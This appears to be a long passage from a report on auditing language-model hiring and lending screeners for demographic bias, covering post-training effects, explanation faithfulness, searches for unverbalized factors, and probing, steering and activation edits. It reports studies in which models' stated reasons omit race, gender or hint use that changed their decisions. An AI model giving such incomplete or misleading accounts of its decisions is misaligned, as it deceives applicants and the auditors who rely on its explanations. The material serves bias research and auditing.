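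This fits the idea that models learned less about treating disabled people fairly, but the evidence covers only three groups in one model family, and the safety examples are only about 5% of the full set of 2.15 million. The order of the groups also doesn't match well. Race had more examples about treatment and equal standing than gender, but across the ten pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women more than the advantage for Black candidates. To test the explanation properly, someone would have to retrain the same model with more examples about disability and see whether the penalty shrinks.

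The researchers also gave Olmo-3-32B two candidates, changed one stated attribute of the first, and recorded how the model's internal activations changed at each layer, the successive steps of its computation. They measured how far each change pointed toward choosing the first candidate, before and after post-training. At the final layer, post-training shifted the effects of gender (+0.267) and race (+0.440) toward selection, and the effect of disability (−0.083) away from it. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was slightly positive (+0.049), but still the smallest of the three.

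The model computes its answer from the final layer's activations, so at that layer this measure is nearly the same as the decision itself. It mostly confirms that the decisions are biased and does little to explain why. The earlier layers show roughly where the difference emerges, but the researchers didn't test whether altering the activations changed the decision.

### What stating the attributes costs

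A block that says "Black" and "reports a disability" gives the model unambiguous information. It also makes it possible to test the effect of disability, which names don't signal. But most employers try to keep this information away from the people and software that score applicants. An explicit statement may also prompt more careful answers from a model, or reveal that the comparison is a test. Real information about disability usually arrives indirectly, through a career gap, a charity or a request for more time, and the word "disability" doesn't distinguish between deafness and depression. The 6% figure therefore measures how models respond to the label, and a more realistic signal could have a larger or smaller effect.

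*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten openly available models before and after post-training, using pairs of short candidate profiles for 76 occupations. The profiles signaled race and gender through names and age through graduation dates. Post-training moved decisions toward Black and female candidates by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Without two of the models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the average shift for race was close to zero. Both had penalized Black candidates by about 7 points before post-training, and the penalty almost disappeared afterward. The shift for gender fell to 0.5 points without one unusual model, but it remained significant.

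So the growing preference for Black candidates that Wang and colleagues found doesn't clearly carry over to names. The two studies mostly used different models, which could also explain why their results differ. In both studies, post-training made models much more responsive to qualifications. In Bone and colleagues' data, the share of the variation in decisions explained by qualifications rose from 9.3% to 16.5%, while the share explained by race, gender and age barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.6%.

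The clearest change was for age, which Wang and colleagues did not test. Post-training lowered older candidates' chances by 3.6 points on average, and lowered them in eight of the ten models. Intermediate versions of Olmo 3 suggest that most of this drop came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage also produced the largest improvement in choosing candidates by their qualifications, so a developer can't simply skip it.

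An employer can test how its system treats older applicants by varying the graduation date in its randomized profiles. It should vary years of experience separately, because otherwise the estimated weight on age will also include the weight the system gives to experience.

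## Comparing the model's stated reasons with what changes its decision

A language model that rejects an applicant can also state its reasons. For the junior accounting job, it might write that the applicant has never used the required software and that her eight months away from work cast doubt on her current skills. A recruiter can read this in seconds, while estimating how much weight the system gives each factor requires testing it on hundreds of invented profiles. An employer might therefore read a few hundred explanations, find no mention of race or sex, and conclude that neither affects the decisions.

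### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it would convince a reader, and faithful if it names what affected the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) divides unfaithful explanations into incomplete ones, which omit something that affected the decision, and unsound ones, which cite something that didn't.

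An earlier experiment shows how a model's explanations can be incomplete. GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, an intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The model often cited skills and age in its explanations, but it never cited sex in 100 trials of each version. It justified one choice by the younger candidate's problem-solving and another by the older candidate's life experience, and either explanation would satisfy a recruiter who saw only one version.

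Castleman and colleagues found that models screening résumés sometimes described two candidates as equally qualified, then justified choosing one by citing the "better formatting" of that candidate's résumé, even though both résumés had similar formatting.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models are unlikely to do much better, because they produce explanations by the same process as any other text, with no access to how they reached the decision. But explanations do carry some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models yes-or-no questions about described cases, such as whether an employee with a certain salary and commute would soon quit. Other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different case, with and without reading the explanation:

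gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanation eliminates. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, and their wording doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

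When the task was to predict someone's income, misleading explanations were more common if education or occupation changed between the two cases, but not if sex or race did. This suggests that much unfaithfulness comes from difficulty describing a complicated judgment rather than from concealing prejudice.

### A search for factors the reasoning omits

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for unverbalized factors, which change a model's decisions without appearing among its reasons. A factor has to meet two conditions. Changing it must shift decisions significantly in one direction, according to McNemar's test, and the reasoning must cite it in no more than 30% of discordant pairs:

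citation rate = discordant pairs in which either version's reasoning cites the factor / all discordant pairs

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. In 60 pairs the decisions are discordant, meaning only one applicant advances, and in 45 of those it is the woman. If the model's reasoning cites gender in 6 of the 60 discordant pairs, the citation rate is 10% and gender is an unverbalized factor. The rate excludes pairs with matching decisions. A detail repeated from the résumé counts as cited only if the model uses it to justify the decision.

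For hiring, the team used 1,336 résumés and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. The search has six steps:

1. **Group the inputs.** Software sorts the résumés into ten groups with similar text and takes three from each.
2. **Propose factors.** A language model reads those 30 résumés, but none of the decisions, and lists details that might sway a biased evaluator. For each one, it writes instructions for adding the detail to a résumé and for removing it. The hiring task produced 260 proposals.
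3. **Create paired versions.** A second model follows the instructions to write two versions of each résumé. A third model rates whether anything else changed, and the search drops a factor if fewer than 75% of the sampled pairs are clean. Together with a check for duplicates, this left 90 factors.
4. **Check the reasoning.** The search drops a factor if the tested model cites it in more than 30% of its answers about the original résumés, or later in more than 30% of discordant pairs.
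5. **Correct for multiple comparisons.** For Claude Sonnet 4, 71 factors entered testing, so a p-value had to be below 5%/71, or about 0.0007.
6. **Stop early where possible.** Testing starts with 200 résumés and adds more in stages. The search accepts a factor early if the evidence is overwhelming, and abandons it if simulations give it less than a 1% chance of ever reaching significance.

Looking at the results repeatedly creates extra chances for a false alarm, so the early thresholds are much stricter:

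threshold = 2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t))

Here t is the share of the résumés used so far, z is the number of standard errors that the final threshold requires, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a final threshold of 0.0007, z is 3.39, and after 60% of the résumés a p-value has to be below about 0.00001. Stopping early saved roughly a third of the requests to the models.

### Hidden preferences in seven models

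The table shows how many percentage points more often each model offered an interview to the favored group. A range means several versions of the test, such as changing pronouns or first names, each found an effect. "Cited" means the search reported no hidden effect and dropped at least one version because the model's reasoning cited the factor.

| Model | Toward women | Toward Black candidates |
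|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | cited | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | cited |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | cited |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | cited | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 |

Five models had a hidden preference for women and five for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks (2025) had already found both preferences by hand on the same résumés, with no mention of race or gender in the models' reasoning.

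The gender result is more reliable than the race result. Women were favored whether the rewriting model was told to make the applicant male or female. In hiring, every version of the test that showed a racial effect made the applicant Black in the "positive" résumé, the one that adds the factor. If the rewriting model tends to improve positive résumés slightly, the improvement would look like a preference for Black applicants. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because in university admissions the same search also turned up a preference for minority applicants when the positive version had a White-sounding name.

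About a third of the effects across hiring, loans and admissions have 95% ranges that include zero, but these ranges are too wide because the method used to calculate them doesn't account for the pairing.

Two decisions from the admissions test show how a model's stated reasons can leave out a preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same application from Christopher Taylor and Christina Taylor, with perfect grades and a mediocre SAT score of 1130. It rejected Christopher, describing the score as a "significant hurdle". It admitted Christina, writing that the score might not fully reflect her potential and praising her computer science club and lawn care business. Every fact it cited was in both applications, but it gave those facts different weight in each explanation, which a reader can't see from one explanation alone.

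QwQ-32B also offered interviews 4.0 points more often to applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for it. Its reasoning cited Spanish in 11.8% of discordant pairs. The example that Arcuschin and colleagues print is apparently one of these pairs, and its reasoning lists bilingualism among the candidate's strengths. To find out whether other languages had the same effect, the team tried French, German and Mandarin on 200 résumés. Spanish had effects of 3.5 to 5.0 points in four models, while French and German had almost none. This hints that ethnic associations matter more than language skill, but the samples were small and QwQ wasn't one of the four models.

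### Cited factors can matter more

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. Few employers would mind if a screener favored résumés with exact employment dates and never mentioned it. Speaking Spanish could be a good reason to interview someone for a job with Spanish-speaking clients.

Preferences that appear in the stated reasons can also be unfair. Moving the applicant's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the interview rate by 20 points, and the reasoning cited location in every pair where the decisions differed. In another test, better English raised the rate by 21.5 points, and 79% of the answers cited it. Both effects are at least four times the size of a typical hidden preference in the table, and both could exclude immigrants who would do the job well. The search excluded these preferences because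 they appeared in the stated reasons, so an employer that used it as its only check would miss them.

Grok 4.1 Fast's answers were the most open about demographics. In admissions, 67.5% of its answers to unedited applications discussed race, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Some counted race in an applicant's favor, stating that it "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, its answers mentioned applicants' backgrounds but described them as irrelevant. Across the three tasks, 30 factors were hidden in at least one other model. Of these, 27 didn't count as hidden for Grok, because its reasoning mentioned 10 of them and the other 17 had no significant effect on its decisions.

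This openness is useful to an auditor, who can at least see what to investigate. But the search counts a factor as cited even when the explanation dismisses it as "irrelevant". An explanation that calls race irrelevant when race changed the decision would be more misleading than one that doesn't mention race, and the search would discard the evidence. Nobody knows whether Grok gives such explanations, because the search dropped many of these factors before measuring their effects.

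### What the search can miss

To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues used prompts to plant preferences in Gemma 3 27B and had it judge loan applications. They instructed the model to hide the preference in 40 cases and to state it openly in another 40. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences (85%), got the direction of each one right, and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the citation checker misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a citation.

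These planted preferences were extreme, because the prompt told the model always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other. A preference of three points is much harder to detect. With 1,600 pairs, 20% of them discordant, and a threshold of 0.001, the search has an 80% chance of finding an effect of about 4.6 points. When the team ran the loan search five times on one model, they found a gender preference every time but an ethnic preference only twice. Failing to find a factor is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect.

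The hiring test also used only one job description, for a technology job at Meta, so it can't show whether the preference for women extends to nursing or warehouse work. And the search can test only what someone proposes, so an employer should add its own suggestions, especially from people who know the job and from groups the system might disadvantage.

Because of poor edits, the quality check dropped 65% of the factors proposed for the hiring test, including important ones such as age. The rewriting model made applicants look older by giving them jobs going back twenty years, and younger by cutting their work history to three years, which changed their experience as well as their apparent age. The test of school prestige compared Harvard bachelor's degrees with two-year community college degrees, so it also changed the level of the degree. An employer can avoid both problems by writing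 the edits itself, for instance by changing only the graduation date or only the name of the college.

The citation checker, GPT-5-mini, agreed with the consensus of two human readers on 84% of 100 samples. It erred more often by reporting citations that weren't there, so the method misses some unverbalized factors, but those it does report are more credible. The 30% cut-off has little effect on the totals, because the reasoning usually cites a factor in either most discordant pairs or hardly any. The cut-off matters more to individuals, because a factor cited in 40% of discordant pairs counts as openly stated even though the reasoning in the other 60% never mentions it.

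### When the reasoning cites a proxy

The stated reasoning may also give an acceptable-sounding reason in place of a protected attribute that affected the decision. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examines how this could happen in Qwen3-8B, a small model that decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The researchers took eight résumés on which the model's answers varied and gave each one names typical of Black women, Black men, White women or White men. They generated 500 chains of thought for each combination of résumé and group, then restarted the model from each sentence to measure how that sentence changed the chance of an interview.

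Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified strongly favored rejection. Some sentences appeared more often for Black women and others for White men, and these differences tended to match the direction of the model's preference. On average, the sentences statistically accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision.

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The candidate's name changes which facts the model mentions, and those facts then influence its decision, so the model isn't necessarily deciding first and inventing reasons afterward. Its written reasons can affect the decision and still be incomplete. The 77.5% figure comes from a regression on eight résumés chosen for their unstable results, so it is only a rough guide to other systems. But an employer can easily use the same idea by counting how often "overqualified" or "career gap" appears in the reasoning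 for the same résumé under different names.

Luo and colleagues propose making the decision fit the explanation. A second model lists the facts in the application, marks the ones the explanation credits, and deletes the rest. The first model then decides again without seeing the original application. If the explanation credits only the certificate and the years of experience, the applicant's name can't influence the second decision. On quiz questions with planted hints, this method raised the correlation between what changed the answer and what the explanation credited from 0.27 to 0.87 in one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 in another.

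This method would stop a name from influencing the reasoning, but it would keep any proxy that the model credits in its explanation. For example, if the model praises an applicant for leading a women's engineering society, that detail would remain. The method also assumes that the model will credit the same facts in its second explanation as in its first.

### Do newer models report their reasons better?

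Much of the evidence comes from hint tests. In Anthropic's 2025 version, researchers add a hint about the answer to a question and check whether a model that used the hint admits it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Luo and colleagues found rates of 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B, two small 2026 models. When they told the models to ignore the hints, some hints still changed answers, but Qwen's explanations mentioned this in only 1.9% of cases and Gemma's in 0%. Similarly, an employer who writes "do not consider gender" in a prompt may remove the mention of gender from the model's explanations without fully removing its influence on decisions.

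In an earlier test with planted hints, models trained to reason before answering admitted using the hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models. Arcuschin and colleagues checked whether this advantage extends to factors that nobody planted. They used loan applications to compare QwQ-32B with an ordinary model built on the same base. Each model had three factors that influenced its decisions but weren't mentioned in its stated reasons. The comparison therefore gives no sign that training in reasoning helped, though one pair of models is too few to be sure. They also report that the models cited 97% of their influential factors, but that figure seems too high, because their own breakdown lists 25 of QwQ's 96 supposedly cited factors as having no significant effect.

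Larger models seem better at some related tasks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, and larger models succeeded more often. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) had language models describe the reasons behind another model's scores, as a vendor might do for a recruiter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 were the most accurate, while two small models were right only 71% to 76% of the time about whether a factor raised or lowered the score. The small models tended to replace surprising facts with plausible ones. All 19 differences in accuracy between social groups occurred in the less accurate models. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and little benefit from more reasoning.

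Omissions also occur outside tests with planted hints. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behavior in responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. In some cases, a reasoning model's visible reasoning didn't reveal what had driven its answer. They warn that their investigating model's explanations were often partly wrong even when convincing, so they relied only on the measured effects of the edits.

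Asking a model for reasons doesn't clearly make its hiring decisions fairer. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared 18 models' decisions with and without a written rationale, and the ranges for overall bias in the two conditions overlapped substantially. Another difficulty for employers is that many of the newest commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit factors mentioned in the full version.

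### What an explanation tells a rejected applicant

Suppose the accounting applicant receives a letter saying that the system rejected her because she has no certificate. She can check whether that is true, and it is worth checking because models sometimes list something as missing when it is there. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), small open models picked answers to quiz questions from short profiles of films and people, and explained why they had ruled out an alternative. About 32% of the specific objections listed something as missing that the profile did contain. Results may differ for job applications, but an applicant can easily spot this error, and it gives her a strong reason to ask for a review.

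The applicant can't check whether the certificate mattered, but the employer can, by adding one to a copy of her application, as its specification for this job describes. Rastogi shows that this test needs a control, another copy with an irrelevant sentence of similar length added. In one of three runs of the quiz experiment, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the other two runs didn't confirm this. Irrelevant sentences also changed some choices, so a changed decision after one edit doesn't prove that the stated reason was the real one.

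A stated reason can be true even if fixing the problem it names doesn't change the decision. Under the points formula in the previous section, an applicant with a degree, one year's experience, a career gap and no certificate scores 37. A certificate would raise the score to 52, still below the cut-off of 60. More experience alone wouldn't be enough, but a certificate and three more years would bring the score to 61. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) makes the general point that an explanation can be faithful and still give the person no way to change the outcome. The employer's test would wrongly count this letter as a failure. A better letter would list everything that kept the applicant below the cut-off, and the test would then change all of those things at once.

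Even an accurate and complete list of reasons can't show a rejected applicant that the system treated her equally. It might have rejected her for lacking a certificate but advanced a man without one because the model wrote that he could earn it on the job. Both explanations would be true, so she would need to know how the system treated similar applicants, and the employer has those records. If one of the listed reasons is instead that she seems close to retirement, she has good evidence of a problem without seeing anyone else's application.

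## Examining what the model represents internally

A model's written reasons can omit what changed its decision, so some researchers look for the cause in its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes an application. A model can register that a name is a woman's without scoring the application differently, so a checker needs more than one method:

| Claim | Method | Supporting result for the accounting screener |
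|---|---|---|
| Information about sex is present in the activations | Train a classifier on them | The classifier can tell which sex an unfamiliar name suggests |
| The information can change the decision | Steering | Adding a "woman" direction to the activations changes the scores |
| The information does change the decision in ordinary use | Removal | Scores for ordinary applications change once the checker neutralizes the direction |

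### Reading information out of the activations

A classifier trained on activations is called a probe. The checker runs a few thousand applications through the screener, records the activations at one layer, and labels each application with the sex its name suggests. If h is the list of activations, the usual probe calculates:

P(woman's name) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + c))

Training finds the weights w and constant c that best fit the labels. The checker then tests the probe on applications with new names.

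A probe will almost certainly detect the applicant's name, even in a screener that gives names no weight, because the name is in the text and the model has to process it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) builds on an earlier finding by Reblitz-Richardson that probes could detect moral content from the earliest layer of OLMo-2. A model has done very little computation at that layer, so those probes may be responding to little more than the words.

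Probes can also detect something other than the concept they were trained to find. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on scenarios from five ethical frameworks, including justice. The probes were up to 95% accurate in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but they had partly learned how the scenarios were written. When the researchers rephrased the scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with the original ones. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B, but didn't make its ethical judgments more accurate.

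A probe is more useful when the information shouldn't be there. If an employer deletes names and pronouns and a probe can still predict applicants' sex, the remaining text contains proxies. The checker still has to find out whether the scores depend on them.

### Adding a direction

Steering changes the activations while the model is running. The checker adds a direction d, multiplied by a strength α, and sees whether the decision changes:

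h′ = h + α × d

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, computed a direction for expertise by averaging a model's activations over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences typical of beginners. Three small models then decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job, based on 111 résumés. Adding the direction to the activations of one model, Gemma-2-2B, raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%.

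The researchers' results for Llama-3-8B show why steering can't establish how a model ordinarily makes decisions. Subtracting the expertise direction cut the model's hiring rate from 95% to 41%, so the direction could change its decisions. But without steering, the candidates it rejected often scored higher on expertise than those it accepted, so something else must have been driving its ordinary decisions.

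A strong push (a large α) can produce activations that no real application would produce, and the model's response to those is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. A checker should therefore test strengths close to the natural difference between the groups, and also test random directions of the same length. If a random push changes just as many decisions, the original direction has no special importance.

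### Taking information away

In a removal test, the checker runs ordinary applications through the model and neutralizes the information while the model processes them. Suppose a woman's name lowers an application's chance of advancing by five percentage points. If neutralizing the sex direction closes that gap and neutralizing a random direction doesn't, the screener was probably using information that lies along the sex direction. If the gap remains, the screener may be using the same information in a form the checker hasn't located.

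The gap can also close because the edit broke the model. A screener that rejects everyone treats men and women identically, so the checker needs to confirm that the edited model still rates better-qualified applicants higher.

### When anti-bias prompts stop working

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied removal to hiring decisions that did differ by race and sex. Its task, which Fuentes and Mueller later adapted, used 111 real IT résumés, each given names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The mildest was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another also ruled out favoring historically disadvantaged groups.

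With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the four open-weight models had gaps of at most about two points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favor of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

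Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning removed these gaps. They returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The largest gap averaged over the four instructions was 12 points, though some individual combinations reached 15. The gaps always favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

The phrases about diversity on Meta's page don't seem to explain the direction of the bias. Deleting them left gaps of similar size, and the direction was the same with details from General Motors and Palantir. The cause is still unknown. One possible explanation is that bare prompts may look more like tests of bias, but Karvonen and Marks didn't test this.

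Race and gender also influenced the models' decisions here, but keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of either in the models' justifications. The researchers separately examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no acknowledgment of the difference in its reasoning.

The bias also appeared without names. In another test, the researchers anonymized the résumés and added one line listing membership in a college's alumni technology network. The open-weight models favored members from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges may also differ in prestige and academic focus, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

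### The edit, step by step

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the four open-weight models. They took the directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios, so the edit had to carry over to real résumés.

At each layer, they averaged the activations for one group's scenarios (r₊) and for the other's (r₋). The difference between these averages gives a raw direction. They divided each number in it by that number's standard deviation σ, so that numbers which vary a lot from one input to another count for less:

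d = (r₊ − r₋) / σ

For example, each activation might have only two numbers. Say the groups' averages differ by 6 in the first and 1 in the second, and the standard deviations are 3 and 0.25. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives (2, 4), so the second number counts for more even though its raw difference is smaller. Dividing (2, 4) by its length, √20, gives a direction of length 1, u ≈ (0.45, 0.89).

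The position of an activation v along this direction is its projection ⟨v,u⟩, which the checker finds by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The neutral point b is halfway between the two groups' average projections:

b = (⟨r₊,u⟩ + ⟨r₋,u⟩) / 2

The edit should move v along u until its projection is b, and leave everything at right angles to u alone. To do that, it subtracts some multiple k of u. Because u has length 1, subtracting ku lowers the projection by exactly k. The new projection is therefore ⟨v,u⟩ − k, and setting it equal to b gives k = ⟨v,u⟩ − b:

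v′ = v − (⟨v,u⟩ − b)u

Suppose the groups' average projections are 2 and −4, so b is −1. If an activation projects at 3, k is 3 − (−1) = 4, so the edit subtracts 4u and moves the projection to −1. If an activation projects at −6, k is −5, so the edit adds 5u and the projection is again −1. After the edit, every activation in both groups has the same projection onto u.

A simpler method sets every projection to zero, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their activations are unusually large. If the groups' averages were 102 and 96, setting every projection to zero would shift the activations by about 100, while moving the averages to their midpoint of 99 would shift them by only 3.

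The edit can make decisions more equal, but it doesn't erase all information about race from the model. Because of the scaling, u doesn't point exactly along the difference between the groups' averages. In the two-number example, the averages would still differ by 4.4 in the first number and −2.2 in the second, so a probe could still separate the groups.

### What the edit changed

With realistic prompts, the edit brought every gap below 2.5 points and most below 1. It also closed most of the gap between the colleges, even though the race direction came from scenarios that signaled race in other ways. This result is the best evidence that the models used the colleges as signals of race.

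The table shows the other effects. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | General knowledge | Candidates accepted, simple prompts | Candidates accepted, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
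| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The small changes with simple prompts suggest that the edit didn't close the gaps just by damaging the models. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes with realistic prompts mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising everyone to the favored group's rate would add 6 points to the average acceptance rate, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add 6 more. The model's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made it more lenient for some other reason. An employer using such an edit would have to set its cut-off again and repeat its tests of job relevance.

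Even so, this is strong evidence about how the models behave in ordinary use. Their decisions differed by race and gender before anyone changed their activations, and neutralizing two directions in those activations nearly eliminated the difference.

### Edits that fail in a new format

An edit that works with one prompt may not work with another. Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. Their hiring prompts gave a candidate's name, experience, degree and number of referrals. Gemma favored White and Asian names over Black and Latino ones. The researchers' measure of bias more than doubled when they told Gemma not to discriminate, and four of the six instructions made it reject everyone.

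The researchers looked for a subspace, which is a set of directions taken together, instead of a single direction. They replaced the part of one candidate's activations that lay in the subspace with the corresponding part of another candidate's, and adjusted the subspace to make this replacement change decisions the way swapping the candidates' names did. In Gemma's hiring decisions, the replacement had the same result as swapping the names in up to 84% of test cases. The subspace had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so it probably contained much more than information about race.

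To remove the effect of race, they replaced each candidate's values in the subspace with an average across races:

| Gemma's hiring decisions | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 63.75% | 62.00% | 62.25% | 69.50% | 8.55 |
| After the edit | 66.00% | 67.50% | 67.25% | 66.00% | 5.31 |

The largest gap between groups fell from 7.5 points to 1.5, but the bias score fell by only 38%. The score measures how much decisions vary when the same qualifications appear under names from each of the four groups. It is the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile contributes 43 if one decision differs from the other three, and 50 if they split evenly. The new score of 5.31 therefore means that the name still changed the decision for 11% to 12% of profiles, down from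 between 17% and 20%, even though the groups' rates had become nearly equal.

When Nguyen and Tan deleted the subspace altogether, Gemma rejected every candidate for the hiring task, which gave a perfect bias score of zero.

Editing a subspace learned from college admissions also reduced the bias score for hiring, from 7.28 to 2.67. But when the researchers presented the admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the edit lowered the bias score, but so did replacing the layer's entire contents with an average. The edit transferred even less well in LLaMA.

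Karvonen and Marks's edit generalized much better. They used larger models and a single direction for each attribute, and they applied the edit at every layer. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token of the prompt. No one has tested which of these differences matters. An employer that relies on an edit should retest it whenever the parser's output or the prompt changes, even if only the layout changes.

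### Equal mortgage decisions, unequal activations

A model can also have different activations for different groups while making equal decisions. Two Bank of England researchers, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), showed this for mortgages, not jobs, in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They gave Gemma-3 12B a set of 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the White-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, with 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black name. The 90% range for the gap is about −0.4 to 0.6 points, so this result would meet the one-point tolerance for the accounting job.

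Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations at the last token, where the model produces its decision. At each layer, they subtracted the White-named application's activations from those of its Black-named match and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of the average difference grew from near 0 at the start to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last.

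The difference was about 1% of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. Much of the growth may therefore reflect activations getting larger in general.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the model's activations for 100 pairs of applications. Between layers 18 and 24, adding 40 times the average difference turned nearly all of the 32 approvals of White-named applications into denials. Shifting the activations for Black-named applications toward the White average changed few decisions, whether the model had originally approved or denied them. Shifting those for denied White-named applications toward the Black average also had little effect.

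Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this asymmetry as a hidden directional bias. A simple association between Black names and denial would produce some of it, because pushing an approved application toward the White average would then not lead the model to deny it. The proper comparison is to push denied Black-named applications toward the White average and see whether the model approves them. It rarely did, but they may have started further from the approval threshold.

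The pattern didn't hold across models either. Steering Qwen2.5-14B worked best on Black-named applications, while steering Llama-3.1-8B made its output incoherent. The results therefore don't establish that language models in general associate Black names with denial.

The pushes were also very strong. Changing the name changed 22 decisions in 1,500 pairs. A push 40 times as large as the average shift in activations from a name change shows what the model could do under conditions that a mortgage applicant would never create.

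As a control, the researchers repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group, and steering had much less effect. But the average differences for these pairs were also much shorter, so the same multiplier made a smaller change to the model's activations. In another test, adding 10 times the difference from layer 46 at layer 24 reversed every approval, which they take as evidence that the later layers carry a meaningful racial signal. But that difference is far longer than layer 24's own, so length could explain this result too. Controls of equal length would show whether it explains either result.

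Tripathy and Buckmann also found that tampering with the model's instructions or training could make it discriminate by race. A system that makes equal decisions in an audit can therefore still be misused, so an employer should control who can change it.

### Searching for a race feature

A single number in a model's activations rarely corresponds to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

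h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Nearly all the amounts f are zero for any given input, which is what "sparse" means. Researchers call each direction in the dictionary a feature and try to work out its meaning from the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to accounting certificates. If another responded only to signs that an applicant was Black, a checker could see when it was active and switch it off.

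Tripathy and Buckmann found no such feature in Gemma-3 12B. They used dictionaries of about 16,000 features at four layers and ranked the features by how much their activity differed between Black-named and White-named applications. The top-ranked features had no recognizable connection with race. The dictionaries may have been too small, or the model may spread information about race over many features. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of this research, supports the second explanation, reporting that models often encode demographic biases diffusely. Steering can still detect diffuse information because it uses the average difference across all the numbers.

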